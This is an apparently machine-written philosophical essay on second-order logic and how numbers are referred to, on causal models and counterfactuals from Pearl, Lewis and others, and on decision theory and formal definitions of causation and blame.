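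In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky asks for descriptions "in computable or logical form", and five short axioms with checkable rules seem to qualify. But *Second-Order Logic: The Controversy* explains that a computer following the second-order rules does exactly what it would do if it were using first-order logic to reason about two sorts of objects, numbers and collections of numbers. In first-order logic, some collections may be missing, and if the collection of ordinary numbers is one of them, the axioms no longer rule out the endless chains. The description is effective, but it singles out one structure only if "all collections" means all of them, and nothing the computer does guarantees that.

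### What does "all collections" mean?

Many mathematicians take the phrase at face value. John Corcoran's *Second-order Logic* (2001) defends this attitude, arguing that second-order reasoning is a familiar part of how people think and not something specialists invented for technical purposes. Philosophers are more suspicious. Turner's *What's So Bad about Second-Order Logic?* (2018) says that most of them think second-order logic is bad, and attributes this view to the influence of W. V. Quine, who called it "set theory in sheep's clothing".

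The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite collection is larger than the collection of whole numbers but smaller than the collection of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute it. Yet there is a second-order sentence, containing only logical vocabulary, that some structure satisfies if and only if the hypothesis is true. The objection is that this seems too much for logic to settle. Florio and Incurvati (2019), in *Metalogic and the Overgeneration Argument*, trace the objection to an entanglement between second-order logic and mathematics, and prove that the entanglement depends on how one interprets the logic.

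Quine's phrase exaggerates in one respect, because the axioms of second-order logic do not imply that any infinite set exists. They are true even in a world with a single object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Väänänen compared second-order logic and set theory as foundations for mathematics in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?* (2012) and found it very difficult to see any real difference between them.

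Arithmetic needs much less than the continuum hypothesis does. Adding that every number is finitely many steps from 0 is enough to exclude the endless chains. This requires the idea of "finitely many" but not the idea of every possible collection. The dispute about numbers therefore depends on whether "finitely many" has a definite meaning.

Skeptics say the word "standard" has no more meaning than the axioms give it. Yudkowsky imagines a species that cannot think about all collections but feels that one structure is "fleemer" than the others. If its members cannot connect "fleem" to anything else, the word is empty, and a skeptic would say the same about "standard". On this view, reference to numbers is partly indeterminate. Everything people can prove is true, but some other sentences, possibly including "the contradiction-seeking program never stops", are neither definitely true nor definitely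 false.

Two speakers can nevertheless prove that their numbers match. If each accepts the Peano axioms and they share a language for properties, they can define a pairing that starts from their zeros and prove, using only the checkable rules, that it leaves no number out. Logicians call this internal categoricity. It is a good reply to the worry that you and I might mean different things by "number", though an outsider could still interpret us both as describing the same nonstandard structure.

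Skeptics who doubt that "finite" has a definite meaning must also doubt that "provable" does, because a proof is a finite sequence of steps. Yet they rely on the difference between what people can prove and what they cannot. In the structure where the contradiction-seeking program stops, it stops because it has found a "proof" with infinitely many steps. Anyone who objects that this is not really a proof is using the ordinary notion of finite.

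### Help from physical time

Yudkowsky's reply, in the same dialogue, appeals to physics. After failing to explain which set theory he lives in, one speaker says that he lives in the physical universe. He expects that a program searching for a contradiction in arithmetic will never stop, however long anyone watches. If so, "finitely many steps" means as many steps as a machine could take by some moment in real time. The philosopher Hartry Field had proposed something similar in the 1990s, though the dialogue presents the reply as new.

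His opponent points out that set theorists can prove the Peano axioms consistent, so set theory gives the same prediction without second-order logic. The speaker answers that the same problem arises for set theory, because a program searching for a contradiction in it would have nonstandard stopping times, which he also does not expect to see. He also finds it improbable that physical time obeys infinitely many separate induction axioms by coincidence, when a single second-order rule would explain them all.

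Using physical time to define "finitely many" makes logical reference depend on physical reference. That is reasonable under the thesis, which allows both. But the definition works only if time goes on forever. If the universe can support only a limited amount of computation, physical time can define "fewer than some huge number of steps" but not "finitely many". The definition also requires physical time to contain no nonstandard moments, and one reader was not convinced of this.

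Yudkowsky leaves the argument unfinished. He guesses that an AI should behave as though there were one true mathematical universe that it cannot fully describe, but admits he does not know how to formalize this. His opponent suggests that "second-order logic is how first-order set theory feels from the inside", which he concedes may be right.

### Which objects are the numbers?

Even if axioms single out one structure, they do not determine which objects it contains. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this problem in 1965. Mathematicians often treat numbers as sets, with the empty set, ∅, as 0. In one method, each later number is the set whose only member is the number before it, so 3 has one member. In another, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 has three members. Both satisfy the Peano axioms, but "1 is a member of 3" is false in the first and true in the second. Nothing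 in arithmetic favors either method, and it would be strange if one were correct anyway. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets or any other kind of object, and that arithmetic describes a pattern that many different objects can fit.

Logical pinpointing fits this conclusion, because Yudkowsky claims only to identify the numbers up to isomorphism. The conclusion also weakens Landsburg's complaint that Yudkowsky lists the properties of numbers without trying to explain what they are. Landsburg would start from Bertrand Russell's idea that a number is what all collections of the same size have in common. This explains how people use numbers to count things, but if Benacerraf is right, we can do arithmetic without settling what a number is.

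### How could anyone know about them?

Benacerraf's second problem, from 1973, is to explain how anyone can know about numbers if they have no location and no effects. People know about the sun, by contrast, because it affects them. He assumed that knowledge requires a causal link, and many philosophers have since rejected that assumption. But the problem remains without it, because mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly right, and that would be a great coincidence if nothing explained it.

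Landsburg believes that numbers are "just out there" and that our intuitions have direct access to them. A reader asked whether anyone had ever used this access to learn a fact about numbers that they could not have learned by reasoning alone. That seems the right question, because if the access only gives us what reasoning already does, it does not explain much.

Yudkowsky answers that all our information about numbers comes from physical things that behave as the axioms require, such as calculators, apples in bowls and our own brains. If you have good reason to think that a calculator follows the rules of arithmetic, its display is evidence about numbers, even though no number caused it. This explains well how people know that 2 + 2 = 4, or anything else they can prove. On this view, the axioms specify which structure we mean, so we can't be wrong about whether they are true of it, only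 about whether any structure fits them. The evidence that one does is less direct, because calculators have only ever carried out finitely many steps.

### One kind of fact or two?

Yudkowsky's two kinds of fact, physical and logical, could be reduced to one if logic reduced to physics or physics to mathematics. A reader of *Mixed Reference* thought logic could not be reduced to physics, because any reduction would have to use logic. Someone replied that the laws of physics might still determine which logics are available to beings living under them. In some spacetimes a computer could complete infinitely many steps, and its users could perhaps settle second-order questions that we cannot. That would explain what such beings can find out, but building a machine that can check a fact about numbers does not seem to make the fact true.

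A more thorough reduction would treat mathematics as physical symbols and rules for manipulating them, and talk of structures as an informal aid to mathematicians' thinking. One commenter on *Second-Order Logic: The Controversy* found this view surprisingly well motivated. Its drawback is that arithmetic would depend on how much matter and energy the universe contains. Some computations would need more than the observable universe has, and another commenter argued that these have no result in any physical sense. Ultrafinitists, who doubt that expressions for extremely large numbers refer to anything, accept this consequence, but most mathematicians would rather keep such numbers.

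The physicist Max Tegmark has defended the opposite reduction since the 1990s. According to his mathematical universe hypothesis, the physical world is a mathematical structure, and all other mathematical structures exist in the same sense. He starts from the premise that reality is independent of people. A complete description of it should therefore avoid human concepts such as "particle" and include only abstract objects and the relations between them, which make up a mathematical structure. His conclusion that the world is this structure is open to doubt, since someone can accept that the structure describes the world completely and still think that physical existence is something more.

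Physical reference would also still be necessary if Tegmark's hypothesis were true. "The product is six" would be true of tables in some structures and false of tables in others, so a speaker would need causal links to pick out the table in the room. The phrase "all mathematical structures" raises the same difficulty as "all collections". Tegmark has suggested, partly because of Gödel's results, that perhaps only computable structures exist.

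Keeping both kinds of fact is less economical, but it requires neither an infinite physical world nor the existence of every possible world. It leaves open why physics and logic fit together so reliably. At the end of *Logical Pinpointing*, the imaginary logician asks why 2 + 2 comes out the same each time, then admits the question is "bloody nonsense". A reader answered that the axioms contain no reference to time, so their consequences cannot change. That seems right about numbers, but it does not explain why apples and calculators continue to behave in accordance with the axioms.

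### Functions that measure value

Most of these disputes make no difference to the piles of apples. Every structure that fits the first-order axioms contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 2 × 3 = 6 in all of them. Any program that stops also gives the same answer in all of them. If it stops after 97 steps with the answer 6, we can prove this from the first-order axioms by writing out the steps. So if "happiness" stands for a function that a program can calculate from a finite description of any situation, the status of second-order logic cannot change any of its answers.

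Whether reference to numbers is determinate can matter when a definition covers an endless future. "Nobody is ever tortured again" has the same form as "this program never stops". Physical facts may settle whether it is true of the actual future, but a utility function also ranks futures that will never happen. If one of these is specified by a program that generates it moment by moment, only logic can determine whether it contains torture. If "finitely many" has a definite meaning, there is always an answer, though no program can find it in every case. If reference to numbers is partly indeterminate, some of these futures are neither definitely free of torture nor definitely not, and a utility function that depends on the difference assigns them no definite value.

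Benacerraf's point about sets also applies to value. Two programs that give the same answer in every situation compute the same function, so it makes no sense to ask which of them is really fairness. And if Landsburg is right that people referred to numbers long before Peano, they might also refer to a moral function that nobody has yet written down, provided they use a word like "fairness" consistently enough to pick out one function.

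## How were causes and counterfactuals reduced?

Counterfactuals are claims about what would have happened if things had gone differently. In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky presents them as a case where reduction took a lot of work and eventually succeeded. He uses two sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces to the philosopher Ernest Adams:

- If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot John F. Kennedy, someone else did.
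- If Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't shot John F. Kennedy, someone else would have.

Most people accept the sentence "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have." They accept the first because somebody shot Kennedy, so if it wasn't Oswald, it was someone else. They reject the second because, unless another gunman was ready to fire, Kennedy would probably have survived if Oswald hadn't fired.

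The "would have" sentence is a problem for the thesis. "There are apples on the table" is true because of how the particles on the table are arranged. But in the actual universe Oswald shot and killed Kennedy, so no particles anywhere are arranged into a world where he didn't. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because their brains imagine the alternative so quickly that the result feels like any other fact.

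### Causal models and surgery

A causal model is a set of variables with equations saying how each depends on its direct causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop these models, analyzes the Oswald sentences in *Structural counterfactuals* (2013). Some of his variables, called u, stand for background conditions that the model does not explain. Every other variable has its own equation:

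vᵢ = fᵢ(v, u)

The equation works like an instruction in a computer program. In nature, the values on the right determine the value of the variable on the left.

Pearl's do-operator, do(X = x), changes the model by replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving every other equation alone. This is different from learning that X = x. In an example from Rovelli's *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022), people who enter a hospital are more likely to die of lung cancer, so learning that someone has entered one should raise your estimate of their risk. Keeping people out of hospitals would not lower the risk, because the do-operator removes the link from illness to admission.

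For the assassination, let O = 1 if Oswald shoots, G = 1 if another gunman shoots, and D = 1 if Kennedy dies. Suppose the other gunman acts independently of Oswald and shoots with probability 0.01, and that Kennedy dies if either of them shoots:

O = u₁  
G = u₂  
D = O or G

Pearl evaluates the "would have" sentence in three steps:

1. Update on what happened. Oswald shot and Kennedy died, so u₁ = 1. Oswald's shot is enough to explain the death, so the death is no evidence of another gunman, and the probability that u₂ = 1 stays at 0.01.
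2. Cut and set. Replace O = u₁ with O = 0.
3. Recompute. Kennedy now dies only if G = 1, which has probability 0.01.

The "did" sentence needs no surgery. Keep the fact that Kennedy died, set aside the belief that Oswald shot him, and suppose that O = 0. Since D = O or G, the other gunman must have fired:

P(G = 1 | D = 1, O = 0) = 1

Suppose instead that conspirators had posted a backup gunman with orders to fire only if Oswald didn't. The public could have seen exactly the same events, with Oswald shooting and the backup going quietly home. But in this model, setting O = 0 makes G = 1, so the "would have" sentence is true. The difference between the two cases is a real man with a rifle and orders in his head. Whether the sentence is true therefore depends on how particles are arranged in this universe, even though Oswald did fire in it.

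Pearl also uses the do-operator to define rational choice. An agent should pick the action x with the highest expected utility, the sum over outcomes y of P(y | do(x)) × U(y). (This gets harder when other things in the world depend on how the agent decides.)

### What makes the model true?

A popular view is that a causal model differs from a list of correlations because it also implies counterfactuals. Yudkowsky agrees that it implies them, but he objects to saying that the model is true because its counterfactuals are true, since nobody can compare a counterfactual with a universe that doesn't exist. The actual universe has to make the causal model true, and surgery on the model then gives the counterfactual. Counterfactuals are therefore a case of mixed reference, in which the model is the physical part and surgery is the logical function. The result of the surgery, like the six in the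 apple example, is not located anywhere.

On this view, counterfactuals can have answers that no experiment reveals. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients given the drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm the half who would otherwise have recovered. Both hypotheses predict the same trial results, but they differ on whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Pearl points out that no experiment can measure how many such patients owe their recovery to a treatment, because nobody can test the same patient both with and without it. If Yudkowsky is right, there is still an answer for each patient, because the drug either did or did not do something in her body that led to her recovery.

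### Lewis's nearest possible worlds

David Lewis worked in the opposite order, deriving causes from counterfactuals. In the simplest version of his theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. A counterfactual "if A, then C" is true when C holds in the closest possible worlds where A holds, meaning those most similar to the actual world. If there was no conspiracy, the closest worlds where Oswald doesn't shoot have no second gunman, so Kennedy survives.

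Lewis also believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours, a view called modal realism. Yudkowsky lists it among the "new sorts of stuff" that philosophers add when they should be reducing. That complaint is fair for modal realism but less fair for Lewis's account of counterfactuals. Lewis agreed that the character of our own world makes a counterfactual true, and said that other worlds provide a concise way to describe it. Someone who treats possible worlds as mere descriptions can use the same account.

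A more practical difficulty is what "similar" means. The philosopher Kit Fine considered the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war." A world where he presses it but a disconnected switch prevents the launch is much more like ours than a world devastated by nuclear war, so Lewis's account seems to make the sentence false. Lewis responded with detailed rules about which similarities matter. They allow a small "miracle", a local violation of our laws of nature, so that Nixon can press the button after a past exactly like ours. Pearl thinks surgery is simpler. It changes only what pressing the button requires, so it leaves the switch connected. He shows that his procedure can be restated in terms of possible worlds, provided that worlds with the same history count as equally similar, so the two accounts often give the same answers even though they disagree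 about what is basic.

Surgery also avoids a puzzle about miracles. As Dorr explains in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, if the distant past and the laws together determine everything, then you could have blinked one more time just now only if the distant past had been different or the laws had failed, and neither sounds right. Pearl's surgery changes a description, so it doesn't have to produce a complete physical history that obeys the laws. The thesis requires only that the calculation be well defined.

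### Russell's case against causes

The reduction is complete only if the causal model describes something physical. In 1912 Bertrand Russell argued that physics has no causes. *On Causality and Predictivity* (2026) quotes with approval his remark that the word "cause" never appears in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy because "there are no such things". According to *Causality in Physics* (2026), Russell thought of physical laws as equations that relate whole states of the world at different times, with no direction of influence between them.

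One of his arguments is against the principle "same cause, same effect". Suppose a short circuit causes a fire. Next time it might not, because there could be a sprinkler. To guarantee the fire, the cause would have to include everything that could interfere. For a fire one second from now, that means everything within about 300,000 kilometers, the distance light travels in a second. A state that detailed will almost certainly never occur again, so the principle is either false or applies only once. Physics also gives no reason to call the short circuit the cause and the oxygen in the room a background condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* explains.

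A more influential argument starts from the fact that causes come before their effects, while the basic laws work equally well in both directions of time. If two billiard balls collide without friction, Newton's laws let you calculate their later motion from their earlier motion, or the reverse. The laws therefore support "if they had ended differently, they would have started differently" just as well as "if they had started differently, they would have ended differently."

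The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the laws of physics are not perfectly symmetric in time. Experiments with certain particles imply that reversing time alone changes the laws, and physicists recover the symmetry only by also swapping left with right and positive charge with negative. Rovelli replies that those labels are conventions, so the exception does not give time a direction. Even if Maudlin is right, it is hard to see how the behavior of a few rare particles could explain why stones cause ripples.

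Russell himself later changed his mind about causation, writing in 1927 that "all science rests upon induction and causality" (quoted in Frisch 2020, *Notes to Causation in Physics*). Weaver (2025), in *Causation in Physics*, defends a stronger claim, that some of our best physical theories must include causation in their account of what exists. His arguments rely on the success of experimental physicists, who need to know what causes an effect in order to control it. This is good evidence that causes are real, but weaker evidence that they are fundamental, because something can be indispensable without being fundamental, as wings are to aircraft engineers.

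### The stone in the pond

Rovelli accepts that the elementary laws contain no causes, but he doesn't take this to mean that causes are unreal, since the laws contain no cats either. He traces the direction of causation to entropy, which was low in the past and has been rising since.

In his main example, a stone falls into a still pond and ripples spread out from it. Suppose the stone had not fallen. If you keep the pond's past as it was and calculate forward, the water stays flat. The elementary laws also let you keep the future as it was, ripples included, and calculate backward. The water must then have been moving beforehand in just the right way to produce circular waves with nothing to start them. That history looks absurd because entropy was lower in the past and disturbed water settles down with time. This is why we hold the past fixed when we ask what would have happened.

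If Rovelli is right, causation should have no direction wherever entropy isn't rising, and he describes two such cases. A "stone" with no more energy than a typical water molecule has no detectable effect on the pond. And if two stones collide and we describe only their exact velocities, we can say with equal correctness that without the collision they would have kept their earlier velocities or that they would always have had their later ones.

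Kutach (2005), in *The Physical Foundations of Causation*, similarly uses the laws to explain why causes seem to necessitate their effects, and boundary conditions, such as a low-entropy past, to explain why causes come before their effects.

Other attempts to derive the direction of causation from physics face objections. Lewis relied on the claim that each event leaves many separate traces in the future, any one of which is enough to determine that it happened. That is false in the deterministic theories he had in mind, where a partial trace determines nothing without the rest of the state. David Albert and Barry Loewer start from the low-entropy early universe and argue that the present large-scale state is compatible with many more futures than pasts, so a change now would mostly affect the future. Frisch objects that rising entropy suggests the opposite, since ice cubes of many shapes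 all melt into the same glass of water.

### Causes as ordered laws

Entropy may explain why effects come after their causes, but a causal model also has to specify which variables depend on which. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, complains that the literature is "curiously reticent" about what this dependence is, and offers a definition that does not mention causes.

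In a simplified version of his example, weight (W) and anxiety (A) are unrelated to each other, and both raise blood pressure (H):

H = W + A + e

Here e stands for all other influences, and W, A and e vary independently. We can rewrite the equation as W = H − (A + e), as though weight depended on blood pressure. But the leftover term, A + e, is not independent of H, because H includes both A and e. The original order is better because its leftover terms are independent. Papineau proposes that X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in a series of deterministic laws with independent leftover terms.

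Papineau's definition improves on older theories that identified causation with patterns of correlation. Birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancies, which cause clots too. Suppose the pills add two clots per thousand women and the pregnancies they prevent would also have added two. Women who take the pills then get clots as often as women who don't, so the correlations suggest that the pills have no effect. His laws include both routes, so the pills still count as a cause.

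Independence does not always show which variable is the cause, however. Suppose Y = X + e, where X and e are independent, follow the same bell curve and have an average of zero. Then X = Y/2 + (X − e)/2, and the leftover term (X − e)/2 is independent of Y, so the equations work equally well in either direction. A third variable that correlates with Y but not with X would suggest that X is the cause, but Papineau admits that people can contrive sets of equations that run against the true direction. He would exclude them with further conditions, such as requiring the equations to be genuine laws. Whether his reduction succeeds depends on whether he can state those conditions without mentioning causes.

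Quantum mechanics poses another difficulty, because measurements on entangled particles are correlated in ways that no state of their common source can explain. Papineau replies that such correlations appear only under carefully controlled conditions and the world otherwise behaves as though his deterministic laws held.

Critics also ask why the leftover terms are independent. Papineau points out that physicists make a very similar assumption about microscopic starting conditions to explain why entropy rises. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward argue instead that starting conditions are independent because they have no common cause. If they are right, Papineau's definition is circular. Both sides expect the same independence, so observing it cannot decide between them. Papineau's view assumes less, since it needs only an assumption about starting conditions that physicists already use.

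### Explaining causes by interventions

Woodward's theory is that X causes Y if Y would change under some intervention on X. In a drug trial, for example, a coin toss can decide who takes the drug. To count as an intervention, the toss must fully control who takes it, not affect recovery by any other route, not share a cause with recovery, and leave the other causes of recovery as they were. Because these conditions are all about causes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* concludes that the theory cannot reduce causal claims to non-causal ones.

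Woodward's definition is circular but still informative, because you can check that the coin toss meets the conditions without already knowing whether the drug works. The definition explains how people discover causes better than it explains what causes are. It also doesn't refute the thesis. Causes would be a third kind of fact only if they could differ while everything physical and logical stayed the same, and the definition doesn't imply that they could.

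Pearl pointed out that interventions make no sense for the universe as a whole, because nothing outside it could intervene. Rovelli's account explains this by defining an intervention as any interaction between the system we are modeling and something else whose workings we ignore, such as a meteorite that hits the moon. If we model everything, there is nothing whose workings we ignore, so there are no interventions.

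*Reconciling Causality and Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics with Hamiltonian Causal Models* (2026) connects interventions to physics more directly. It builds causal models from Hamiltonian mechanics, in which a formula for a system's energy determines how the system moves. The paper proves that the work done by an intervention, a quantity of energy, reveals which variables directly affect a given variable, so the arrows in these models correspond to something physical. The proof takes interventions as given, so it supports the reduction but does not complete it.

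*The Physics of Causation* (2026) proposes making causation part of physics from the start. It uses assembly theory, which describes objects by the sequences of steps that can build them, and it treats future events as not yet existing. If this is right, Russell was wrong about physics, but that would not count against the thesis, because causes would be basic physical facts.

### Which variables belong in the model?

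The Oswald calculation also depends on what "Oswald hadn't shot" means. Perhaps his rifle jammed, or the police arrested him that morning. An arrest might have led to tighter security, reducing the other gunman's chance from 0.01 to, say, 0.001. W. V. Quine gave a more extreme example. If Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? The answer depends on whether we keep his ruthlessness or his knowledge of weapons.

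Papineau accepts that the choice of model can change the answer and says that philosophers dispute whether anything beyond convenience determines that choice. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* similarly says that it is easier to build a formalism that gives counterfactuals exact meanings than to write an algorithm that matches what people would say.

A speaker has to choose the variables and where to cut, which makes the reduction less complete than the three-step calculation suggests. This does not make counterfactuals subjective, because once the speaker has chosen, the actual world and the rules of surgery determine the result. Similarly, if someone points at two piles of apples and asks for "the number", there is a right answer once they say whether to add or multiply. Most people agree about Oswald even though they know very little about him, so they probably make similar choices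 without discussing them.

Yudkowsky explains physical reference through causal links, so if causes are large-scale patterns that depend on entropy, reference to physical things depends on entropy too. This is awkward, but the explanation is circular only if people need a theory of causation before they can refer to anything. They don't, because sunlight reaches a child's eyes whether or not the child knows what a cause is.

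## How far have choice, blame and harm been reduced?

To choose, an agent has to compare what would happen if it took each action, so an account of choice needs counterfactuals. *Mixed Reference* describes naive free will as an unfinished reduction, because it explains "I could have stayed at home" with physics, logic and a third ingredient called "choices". Deleting the choices from this picture leaves people as slaves of physics. Yudkowsky thinks this is also a mistake, because reducing choice means saying what a choice consists of.

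### What "could" describes

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), Yudkowsky finds no arrangement of particles that would make it true that a table holding three apples could hold four. He suggests that "could" comes from the way brains plan. A simple planning program starts from the present situation and lists the situations it can reach. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the list. It has to treat its own actions as available from the start, or it would have nothing to search. "I could do X" then means that some action of mine would lead to X, and that I would take it if I wanted to.

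Such a program can be completely deterministic, but it still has to evaluate actions it will not take. It works out that action A leads to X and action B leads to Y, ranks Y above X, and outputs B. "I could jump off this cliff" can therefore be true of someone even if it is physically impossible that their brain will choose to jump. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments, "Choosing does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently." One reader recognized this as classical compatibilism, an old view that free will and determinism do not conflict.

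The computer scientist John McCarthy had developed a similar account. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), he writes that a deterministic mechanism makes the choice, but that it generates the options using a theory in which several actions are possible. On his account, people feel they have free will because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their options.

A critic replied that we might as well say Mars could be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to", which means only that Mars would be elsewhere if it were different. But a person's brain represents possible actions and compares them, and nothing in Mars does this with positions. Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, raised a harder problem. People never think of most of the things they could do, so "could" has to cover options that the search would have evaluated if they had come up, which makes the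 definition of "could" itself partly counterfactual.

Another reader wanted to abandon the word "choice", as chemists abandoned "phlogiston", the substance they once thought burning things released. Someone replied that "choice" is more like "fire", a word people kept after they learned what fire was. The comparison with "fire" seems right for the sense of "could" that people use when deliberating. Anyone who insists that a real choice requires more than one physically possible outcome is using "choice" in a different sense, and Yudkowsky's account does not provide choice in that sense.

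### Supposing that a program gives a different answer

Yudkowsky's planner supposes that "the output of this algorithm" is A, and then that it is B. But if the algorithm and its inputs are fixed, logic alone determines the output, just as it determines that 6288 + 1048 = 7336. The planner therefore supposes a logical falsehood whenever it supposes any other output.

Many theories of rational choice avoid this problem by placing the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". A theory can also avoid the problem for an agent that is part of the world, by applying Pearl's do-operator to the agent's physical action. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) proposes a theory in which choosing differently in a deterministic universe would have required neither breaking a law nor changing the initial conditions.

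In Newcomb's problem, changing only the physical action may not be enough. You can take a closed box, or take both it and a clear box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Changing only your physical action doesn't change the chance that the million is there, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Yet if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average and people who take both receive $11,000.

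Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) by changing the output of the agent's decision function instead of the physical action. The predictor relied on a model of the same function, so the prediction changes too, and taking one box gives the better result. Causal decision theorists think it is enough to change the physical action, and they reject this answer because nothing you do now can affect what is in the box. Sjölander writes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) that there is still no consensus about such problems.

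Functional decision theory needs an operation that takes a false logical sentence and works out what would follow if it were true. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is not clear how to define one, so they assume that the agent's model already shows what depends on the function's output. Ordinary logic does not help, because it counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and is certain it will take the $5. It can then accept "if I take the $10, I will get nothing" and take the $5 for that reason. The post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* points out that this makes the certainty self-fulfilling.

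Probability helps only up to a point. A method called logical induction assigns probabilities to sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved, including sentences about what a program will do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains it as a market in which each sentence is a stock, with prices that no efficient trader can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. But the probability of an outcome given an action is

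P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

If the agent is nearly certain not to take the action, this divides one tiny number by another, and the result may be a poor guide. The agent could occasionally take each action as an experiment, so that no action's probability gets too small. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* notes that this fails with predictors that can't tell when the agent is experimenting, and suggests doing the experiments early in the agent's reasoning.

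### Reasoning about the impossible

Philosophers call counterfactuals with impossible suppositions counterpossibles. On Lewis's theory they are all true, because their suppositions hold in no possible world. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give two examples about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to solve an impossible problem in geometry. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true, while "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false. Their logic allows some counterpossibles to be false by adding worlds where the laws of logic fail. However, it assigns truth values in those worlds arbitrarily, so an agent can't use it to work out what would follow from a particular impossibility.

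Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that agents rarely need such impossible suppositions. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can work like "the winner of the election", which could have referred to someone else. Supposing that my algorithm chose differently then means supposing that I had a different algorithm, which is possible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". The supposition is impossible only if an agent is certain which function it runs and holds that fixed. Few people know which function they run, but an AI that can read its own source code might.

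This avoids the contradiction well, but many algorithms choose A, and the agent has to decide which one to imagine having. For agents that do know their own function, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. He admits that which changes are reasonable depends on context, and that his proposal is not a complete theory.

Hypotheticals don't require impossible worlds to exist. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which are useful for making a decision but don't describe other worlds. The thesis therefore needs a well-defined procedure for constructing hypotheticals. Several procedures exist, but there is no agreed reason to call one of them correct.

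### Who broke the bottle?

Blame also depends on what a person's action caused. Lawyers often ask whether an outcome would have happened but for the action, and Lewis's simplest theory of causation relies on the same question. This "but-for" test fails when there is a backup cause. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause.

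Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that gives the expected answer. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if it shatters:

SH = ST  
BH = BT and not SH  
BS = SH or BH

In the current version, which Halpern introduced in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), X caused Y if three conditions hold:

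1. X and Y both happened.
2. If we change X while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had, Y does not happen.
3. X contains nothing unnecessary. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping it and sneezing" does not count as the cause.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so we can hold BH at 0. If Suzy then doesn't throw (ST = 0), her rock doesn't hit the bottle (SH = 0) and the bottle doesn't shatter (BS = 0), so her throw is a cause. If instead Billy doesn't throw (BT = 0), Suzy's rock still hits the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

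The answer depends on including the two hits in the model. If the model had only the throws and the equation "BS = ST or BT", Suzy and Billy would play identical roles, and no definition that used only the model could distinguish them. Halpern and Pearl published the definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) lists several rival definitions, though researchers still use this one, as in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026).

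Halpern and Hana Chockler also defined degrees of responsibility. If k other votes would have to change before yours became decisive, your responsibility for the result is 1/(1 + k). In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch, so each has responsibility 1/6.

### Blame and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the agent's beliefs and preferences to the causal model. They represent beliefs as probabilities over possible models and situations, and preferences as a utility function. To find how blameworthy an action is for an outcome, they compare it with each alternative:

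blame = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome was with the action than it would have been with the alternative, or zero if it was no more likely. N is a number larger than any action's cost, and it determines how much costs reduce blame. The degree of blame is the largest value the formula gives for any alternative.

Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. If pulling it requires no sacrifice, a person who does nothing has blame 0.8 for the sixth death and none for the others. Now suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing made Tom's death certain, so δ = 1. If dying would have lowered Bob's utility by 90 units and N is 100, his blame is 0.1. If N is 1,000, it is 0.91. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept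 that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome if they would have had no reason to act had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. The bomb will also kill Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would not bother with the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were, so he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

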